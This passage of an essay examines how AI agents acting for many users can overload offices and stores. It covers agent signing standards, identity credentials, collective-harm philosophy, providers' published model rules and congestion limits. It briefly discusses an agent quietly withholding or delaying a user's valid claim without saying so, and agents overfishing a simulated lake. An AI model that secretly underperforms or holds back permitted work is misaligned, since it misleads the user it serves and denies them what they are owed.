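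A token shows that someone earned an allowance, but that person may not be the current visitor. People can give their spare tokens to others, and a criminal with a warehouse of phones can collect tokens from every phone.

### Signing for an agent, and for its user

Websites have had trouble telling whose agent is visiting, as in Amazon's dispute with Meta over Muse. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would settle that kind of dispute, using much the same idea as DKIM signatures in email:

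1. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at a known address on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so that someone who copies it can't use it elsewhere or much later.
3. The receiving website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

The standard builds on a method for signing web requests that was itself standardized in 2024. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group for the standard, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way, Amazon's cloud business added support for the standard, and Visa built a scheme for shopping agents on top of it.

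A signature from OpenAI shows that a request came from OpenAI's servers, but not which customer sent it. If a store gave each signing company one rate-limit bucket, millions of people with dots would share OpenAI's. The store needs to know whether two requests come from different people, even if it doesn't learn who they are.

In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed adding that information by extending the system behind "sign in with" buttons. The agent would carry one token that identifies its user, another that describes the agent, and a third that records what the user has authorized the agent to do and until when. In the price-match example, a store would see that a particular customer had authorized a particular agent to claim refunds until Friday. It could then limit claims per customer and reject any attempt by the agent to change the delivery address.

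In 2025, Alan Chan, who also worked on the study of flooded government services, and other colleagues proposed binding an agent or its actions to a legal identity, so that someone harmed by an agent knows whom to hold responsible. They argue that improving the agents themselves can't provide this, because it depends on shared systems outside the agents, much as online shopping depends on card payments.

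Delegation tokens can also be too broad. A user who wants to avoid constant questions may authorize "anything to do with my household" for a year, and a store can then learn very little from the token about what the user meant.

### Who checks identity now

AI providers already ask some users for documents. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organizations to verify themselves with a government ID before they can use some of its advanced models in their own software. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, which makes the limit a token bucket with a capacity of one, so an ID can verify at most five organizations in a year. Anthropic asks for documents only when an account looks suspicious. This spares most customers the check, but Anthropic has to notice the signs.

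Government systems reach more people. Schmitz and colleagues count more than 100 jurisdictions with some digital identity infrastructure, though its maturity varies greatly. A 2024 regulation requires every European Union country to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Also in 2024, a group of cryptographers warned that the wallet's planned signatures would let websites link a person's visits, which Adler and colleagues wanted to prevent.

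Many public offices can already count requests per person without a new system, because a tax office knows its taxpayers and a benefits office has to know whom it is paying. Counting requests this way is harder for a public consultation or a freedom-of-information office, where the law may let anyone write in without proving who they are.

### Surveillance, exclusion and rented identities

A credential that hides a person's name protects them only if the website requires nothing else. A website that also requires a phone number or a payment card can link their visits as before. Once nearly everyone has a credential, websites that never needed one may start to require it, even from people who only want to read. Sun and colleagues note that strong identity reduces access and privacy.

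World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, runs one of the largest attempts at proof of personhood. It scans people's irises to prevent anyone from enrolling twice. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in 2024, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. A credential can be designed to hide someone's browsing, but people still have to trust the issuer when they enroll.

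The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so they can't enroll in a system that requires it. Biometric scans avoid the need for documents, but even rare errors add up when many people enroll. Checking N people for duplicates means comparing N(N − 1)/2 pairs. With a billion people and one false match per trillion comparisons, the system would wrongly reject about 500,000 people as already enrolled. Each of them would need another way to enroll, such as an office with staff who can override the result.

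People also sell or lend credentials. In 2023, news reports described traders offering access to World's credentials for about $30. At that price, faking 5,000 supporters of a parking fee would cost $150,000, compared with $1,300 using US phone numbers at 26 cents each. The credential prices out most people who would want to fake support for a parking fee, but it wouldn't deter a government or a company with millions at stake.

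Personal agents may make it easier for people to rent out their credentials. Lending someone a passport or a phone is risky and inconvenient, but a person who is used to authorizing agents could authorize a stranger's agent in a few seconds, for a small monthly payment. The signature would look normal. An issuer can discourage this by making credentials expire unless people renew them in person, but this burdens anyone who lives far from an office.

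Whoever issues credentials gains power over the people who need them. A government could withhold them from its critics, and a company could withdraw one by mistake and lock its owner out of dozens of services. Having several issuers reduces this danger but loosens the rate limit. Today, a person wrongly banned from a service can open another account. If each person had a single, lasting pseudonym there, the ban could last for life, so a service that adopts such pseudonyms needs a much better appeals process than most have now.

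These drawbacks are easier to justify when the service is giving out something scarce. Limiting payments or votes to one per person already requires a check for duplicates. An anonymous token is enough for reading a website and carries less risk. A public office could also reserve part of its capacity for a slower queue for people without credentials, so that a flood of unidentified requests delays only that queue.

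### Where a limit can still reach

A provider and a receiving service count different sets of requests. If a user's agent sends one complaint to each of 500 councils, the provider can see 500 complaints from one account, while each council sees one. But if a user splits requests to one council evenly among agents from three providers, each provider sees a third of them and the council sees them all.

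The provider earns money from use and loses none when the council's backlog grows. The council has a strong incentive to limit requests, including those it is legally required to answer. A provider can change a limit for all its users in a day, whereas thousands of small offices would each have to set up their own, and many have no engineers.

When someone runs an open model at home, no provider sees their requests, so there is no account to limit and no one to check their identity. The owner can also delete any limit written into the agent's software.

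The owner's hardware still limits how much an agent can write, but only loosely. A computer that produces 50 words a second could write a 400-word complaint every eight seconds, or more than 10,000 a day. Only the services that receive the complaints can refuse them.

If a receiving service accepts only agents signed by a few large companies, it shuts out everyone who runs an agent at home, including honest people who do so to keep medical or legal matters private. Small mail servers were shut out in the same way. A credential that belongs to the user avoids this, because an agent on a home computer can present it as easily as one in a data center, and both count toward the same person's limit.

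Some uses of an agent run at home never involve a service that could apply a useful limit. An agent that writes malware may not contact any service until the attack begins. One that pieces together a stranger's address may visit 40 public websites once each, looking to each like an ordinary reader.

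## What an agent should weigh when millions of users can ask the same thing

An agent can stay within every rate limit, do exactly what its user wants, and still help produce a result that every user dislikes. Suppose each of a city's million residents has an agent that could send the city an inquiry about a minor matter. The answer is worth $5 to the resident who asks, but handling the inquiry costs the other residents $20 in total, or about two-thousandths of a cent each, through slower service and higher taxes.

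Nobody notices a loss of that size, so an agent that cares only about its own user will send the inquiry. If all million agents do so, each resident gains $5 but loses about $20 to other people's inquiries, for a net loss of about $15.

| Share of residents who send an inquiry | Result for a resident who sends one | Result for a resident who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$3 | −$2 |
| 25% | $0 | −$5 |
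| 50% | −$5 | −$10 |
| 100% | −$15 | n/a |

In every row, a resident who sends an inquiry does $5 better than one who doesn't, so loyal agents keep sending them even when everyone is losing. While few people have agents, the people who have them gain at everyone else's expense. Once more than a quarter of residents send an inquiry, even the senders are worse off than if nobody had sent one.

An agent could favor its user and still avoid this, as long as it gave a dollar lost by strangers more than a quarter of the weight of a dollar gained by its user. But it would have to know about the $20 loss, and it would miss that loss entirely if it ignored any loss smaller than a cent per person. Some inquiries should still be sent, since a report of a gas leak may be worth thousands of dollars. The residents do best if they send every inquiry worth more than $20 and no others.

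### Whether one request makes a difference

Philosophers have long argued about harms that are too small to notice individually. In a 1975 example by Jonathan Glover, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from anyone to matter.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the current running through each of a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

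Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that a single act usually matters, at least on average. If a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. Buying one chicken therefore increases the number ordered by one on average. Julia Nefsky replied that some harms have no sharp threshold, so there may be no particular act that triggers them.

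Requests to an office are closer to Kagan's chickens, because each takes up staff time that someone else is waiting for. In the simple queue described earlier, for an office that can handle 100 cases a day, one extra case adds an average of

arrivals / (capacity − arrivals)²

days to other people's waits, added together. That is 0.2 days when 80 cases arrive daily, 3.8 days when 95 do, and 99 days when 99 do. The same letter therefore causes about 500 times as much delay at the busiest of these offices as at the quietest. An agent that accepts Parfit's conclusion still has to find out which kind of office it is writing to.

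### Treating an answer as a policy

A model tends to respond to similar messages in similar ways, so its answer to one person is in effect its answer to everyone who sends that message. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, applies this idea to requests that some people might misuse. Because Claude usually can't check who is asking or why, Anthropic suggests that it imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them.

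Anthropic gives the example of someone asking which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant if someone asks for detailed instructions for making one.

Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to hurt people. Other tasks are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the tasks can't do much damage or because the other senders benefit a great deal.

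Anthropic doesn't give a formula, but a simple one captures the reasoning. Let q be the share of senders who mean harm, b the benefit of an answer to each harmless sender, and H the expected harm that the answer adds for each ill-meaning one. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − q) × b > q × H

Suppose one in every thousand people who ask about household chemicals means harm, and an answer is worth $2 to each of the others. The 999 harmless people gain $1,998 in total. If the answer raises the malicious person's chance of causing a $50,000 injury by one percentage point, it adds $500 of expected harm, so Claude should answer. Detailed instructions that raised that chance by ten points would add $5,000, so Claude should decline to give them.

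Suppose a million people ask for help making a virus spread more easily, and all but one are researchers who would each save $1,000 worth of time. Together the researchers would gain about $1 billion. If the help gave the one person who meant harm an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the expected harm would be $10 billion. That is ten times the benefit, so Claude should refuse, even though 999,999 of the people asking have done nothing wrong.

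Nobody can measure such probabilities well, and a clever user could argue about each of them. So for a few of the most serious dangers, including mass-casualty weapons, Anthropic sets fixed limits that users cannot override, whatever reasons they give.

The number of senders doesn't change the best response in these calculations, because if ten times as many people ask, the benefit and the harm both grow tenfold. Thinking in policies therefore doesn't make an agent stricter as its provider grows, although the provider will see more total harm.

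Anthropic adds that this way of thinking can help when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Like monitoring across accounts, it probably helps most when the pieces are unusual.

### What the published rules say about other people

Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Claude is supposed to weigh a harm partly by how many people it affects. Anthropic also says that a lie that seems kind in one conversation could damage trust in a system that talks with so many people, and that nudging all of them toward the same opinion could affect society more than a single person doing the same would.

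Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user requests, which matters for agents that start work unasked. If an agent notices a price drop and proposes a refund claim, the claim is partly the agent's idea, so the agent has more reason to consider the effect on the store than if the user had asked for help filing one.

The Model Spec sets out OpenAI's rules for its models. The April 2025 version describes its top-level rules as mostly prohibitions, covering areas such as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law (OpenAI, 2025). A truthful complaint to a slow housing office involves none of these. The October version lists the risk that an assistant pursues the wrong goal because it misunderstood the task or a website misled it (OpenAI, 2025). Agents can flood the office with complaints without any such error,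 since each may understand its user perfectly.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* list the changes of August 18, 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits. The list doesn't mention the combined effect of many users' requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes wide access to AI as the best path forward. That is a good aim, but it also means more agents in the same queues.

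Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to keep people in meaningful control of very powerful AI. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) says the code ranks above the policies of the business that deploys a model, which in turn rank above the user's preferences. A model must fail at a task rather than meaningfully violate the code. A model working on its own needs an agreed stopping point and can't continue past it without new permission.

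That last rule would help with an agent that kept refiling the same complaint all year because its user had forgotten about it. But human control doesn't prevent a flood of letters if a million people each approve one.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 for law-following AI, which means developers should design agents to refuse their principals' orders to break the law. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to a principal and indifferent to the law. Law-following agents would protect third parties wherever the law already does, and their limits wouldn't depend on one company's idea of what is good for society. This design wouldn't reduce the number of letters, though, since each is legal.

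### What one agent can't see

An agent can account for mixed intentions by imagining who might send a message, because the wording and context give some evidence of who the senders are. But the agent can learn very little from them about whether 40 agents or 400,000 are sending the same thing today, or whether the office has spare staff. It needs both facts to judge the burden on the office.

An agent can badly misjudge an action by imagining that everyone does it. Calling the dentist isn't wrong just because nobody would get through if every patient called at nine on Monday morning.

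People seem to consider how many others want to do the same thing when they judge such cases. In 2020, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked participants about a fisherman who switches to a more powerful hook that would empty the lake if many others used it too. Participants judged the switch less acceptable when many other fishermen were interested in the hook than when few were.

An agent can follow a rule that works well if every other agent follows it too. For example, it could send urgent requests immediately and the rest at a random time before the deadline. Suppose 10,000 people can claim a refund on a TV within two weeks of a price drop. If all their agents file in the first hour, the store gets 10,000 claims in that hour. If each agent instead picks a random hour within the two weeks, the store gets about 30 an hour, and every claim is still filed on time.

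Random timing spreads out a peak in requests but doesn't reduce the total, so it isn't enough for an office that gets more requests every week than it can handle. It also requires agents to pick their times independently, and agents that share a model may not do that unless the software around them supplies the random number.

### Signals that tell agents to slow down

The internet had a similar problem in the 1980s. In October 1986, data transfer between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. When data got lost on the crowded links, computers sent it again, which made the crowding worse.

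Van Jacobson, who worked at one of the sites, published a remedy in 1988. Each computer treats missing data as a sign of congestion and slows down. In the classic version, it roughly halves the amount of data it has in transit, then increases that amount a little with each successful round trip. No computer needs information about the other senders. Most people have never heard of the rule, because it came built into their operating systems.

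This is encouraging, since a few providers could build similar defaults into their agents. But the internet's rule divides capacity among connections rather than people, so a program that opens four connections can get about four times the share of a program that opens one. An agent could similarly gain an advantage by sending one complaint as four.

Websites can already return a standard code that means "too many requests" and include how long to wait. A public office could also publish its backlog. An agent might then tell its user that a complaint about a slow lift will take nine weeks if filed today but two if filed next month, and let the user choose.

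Publishing the same signal to everyone can also cause crowding, as the shared warning did in the road experiments. If every agent learns that the office is quiet on Thursday, many will choose Thursday and the office will become busy. The office could avoid this by offering each agent its own time slot, as a clinic does with appointments. Someone outside the office should also be able to check the published backlog, because an office that dislikes complaints has a reason to exaggerate it.

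GovSim, the simulated lake that most groups of agents emptied, is a small test of this kind of reasoning. In one version, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues told the agents what would happen if everyone caught more than a certain amount, and the fish lasted significantly longer. This suggests that agents can restrain themselves when they think about what happens if everyone acts alike. But the researchers supplied the safe amount, which an agent writing to a real office doesn't know. The lake also had only five agents, all with the same goal.

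### Combining requests or making them unnecessary

Suppose 400 tenants each have an agent complain about the same broken lift. If the landlord needs 20 minutes to log and answer each complaint, that takes about 133 hours in total. A joint complaint with 400 names might take three hours. An agent's provider could notice the duplicates, but only by comparing what tenants privately told their agents, and it would miss tenants who use another company's agent.

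The landlord can do this more easily, because its website could show each agent the existing complaint and let the tenant add their name and anything that makes their case different. If one of the 400 tenants uses a wheelchair and can't leave the building, the landlord should be able to see that. Many software projects already ask people to search for an existing bug report before filing a new one.

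Agents might also negotiate. In the example of the city, an inquiry costs other residents $20, so they could pay someone $6 not to send one and still save $14. But other people would then threaten to send inquiries they had never planned to send, and the city couldn't tell which threats were real. It would do better to publish the answer once where every agent can read it, because a page view costs almost nothing.

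Providers could encourage all of this through defaults. Anthropic says it can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal, and that it may give Claude more specific guidelines for that reason. A guideline could tell agents to look for a published answer first, join an existing complaint if there is one, keep letters short and spread out anything that isn't urgent. These habits would burden users very little, and much less than refusing to send any claim worth less than $20.

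### Why a valid claim shouldn't depend on the length of the queue

A person's right to a benefit they are owed doesn't weaken because a million other people are owed one too. The example of the city leaves this out because it treats every request as a small favor that burdens the system. A $30 refund may be trivial to one user and a week's food to another, and the agent may not know which. If agents dropped claims below a certain amount to reduce that burden, companies could also profit by overcharging everyone by slightly less than that amount.

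Lawyers have faced a similar conflict for centuries. A lawyer doesn't drop a client's good case because the court is busy. But lawyers also owe duties to the court, and US federal judges can penalize those who file claims that have no basis in law or fact or are meant only to cause delay. These duties cover the quality of a lawyer's filings, while the court manages its own backlog.

I think the same division suits agents. An agent should refuse to invent facts, send duplicates or pad a letter to 40 pages. It can tell its user that a claim is weak, or that waiting a week would get a faster answer. If the user still wants to send a truthful claim today, the agent should send it.

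An agent that holds something back should admit it. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to do a worse job on purpose while implying that it did its best. Under that rule, an agent couldn't leave a complaint unsent for a month to help the council without telling the user.

### When only one provider's agents hold back

Restraint also puts a provider at a disadvantage. Suppose two providers each serve half of the city's residents, and only the first tells its agents not to send the $5 inquiries. Its users lose $10 each, while the second provider's users lose $5 each. The first provider's users are still better off than if everyone had sent an inquiry, which would have cost them $15 each.

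This depends on the provider's size. If a provider serves a share s of the residents, and everyone else sends an inquiry, holding back saves each of its own users 20 × s dollars in costs and loses them the $5 benefit. Its users gain as a group if

20 × s > 5

which means the provider needs more than a quarter of the residents. A smaller provider makes its own users worse off by holding back, even though it helps the city as a whole.

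A large provider may not be able to maintain this restraint, because any one of its users can gain $5 by switching to the rival. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users copied whoever had earned more, and large groups mostly ended up with selfish agents. If enough users leave that the provider's share falls below a quarter, restraint no longer pays even for those who stay. A rule that applies to every provider removes the reason to switch.

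### Who should set the limit

A provider that decides which requests are worth sending gains political power. If half of a country's citizens write to their government through one provider's agents, that provider could halve the complaints about a policy by changing a default setting. The government might not notice, or it might have asked for the change. The provider would have a conflict of interest if the complaints were about its own data centers.

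Anthropic warns about AI that helps small groups gain illegitimate power. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such groups have always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Slowing everyone's mail to the government would be a much milder use of power than seizing a country, but harder to detect.

This is a good argument for having laws and receiving services set the limits. US courts let governments restrict the time, place and manner of speech if the rule doesn't depend on what people are saying, serves a significant public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and leaves people other good ways to say it. A ten-page limit on each complaint could pass this test, but one that covered only complaints about the police would not. These constitutional rules generally don't bind a private company that adjusts its own agents.

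British freedom of information law already accounts for the combined burden of similar requests. A public body such as Transport for London can refuse a request if finding the information would take more than 18 hours of staff time. It can add up the time for similar requests from different people if they arrive within 60 working days and the senders seem to be acting together or as part of a campaign. People who think a refusal is wrong can complain to an independent regulator.

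The rule fits a campaign better than it fits many agents acting separately. If a thousand agents ask for the same records because they all read the same headline, their users haven't agreed on anything and may not know about one another. A legislature could extend the rule to cover them, but an office could then refuse a person's first and only request because of what strangers had asked. A fairer rule would require the office to answer once in public and direct everyone else to that answer.

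Receiving services can't have the final say either, because the complaints may be about them. A limit needs published reasons and someone independent to hear appeals. It also needs an exception for emergencies, because a tenant with a gas leak can't wait for an appeal.

A public limit would also give law-following agents a clear rule. If the law allowed one freedom-of-information request per person per week, an agent designed to obey the law would not send a second that week, without estimating the office's backlog. Competitors' agents would do the same if they had the same design. The office would still have to enforce the limit against agents that aren't designed to obey the law.
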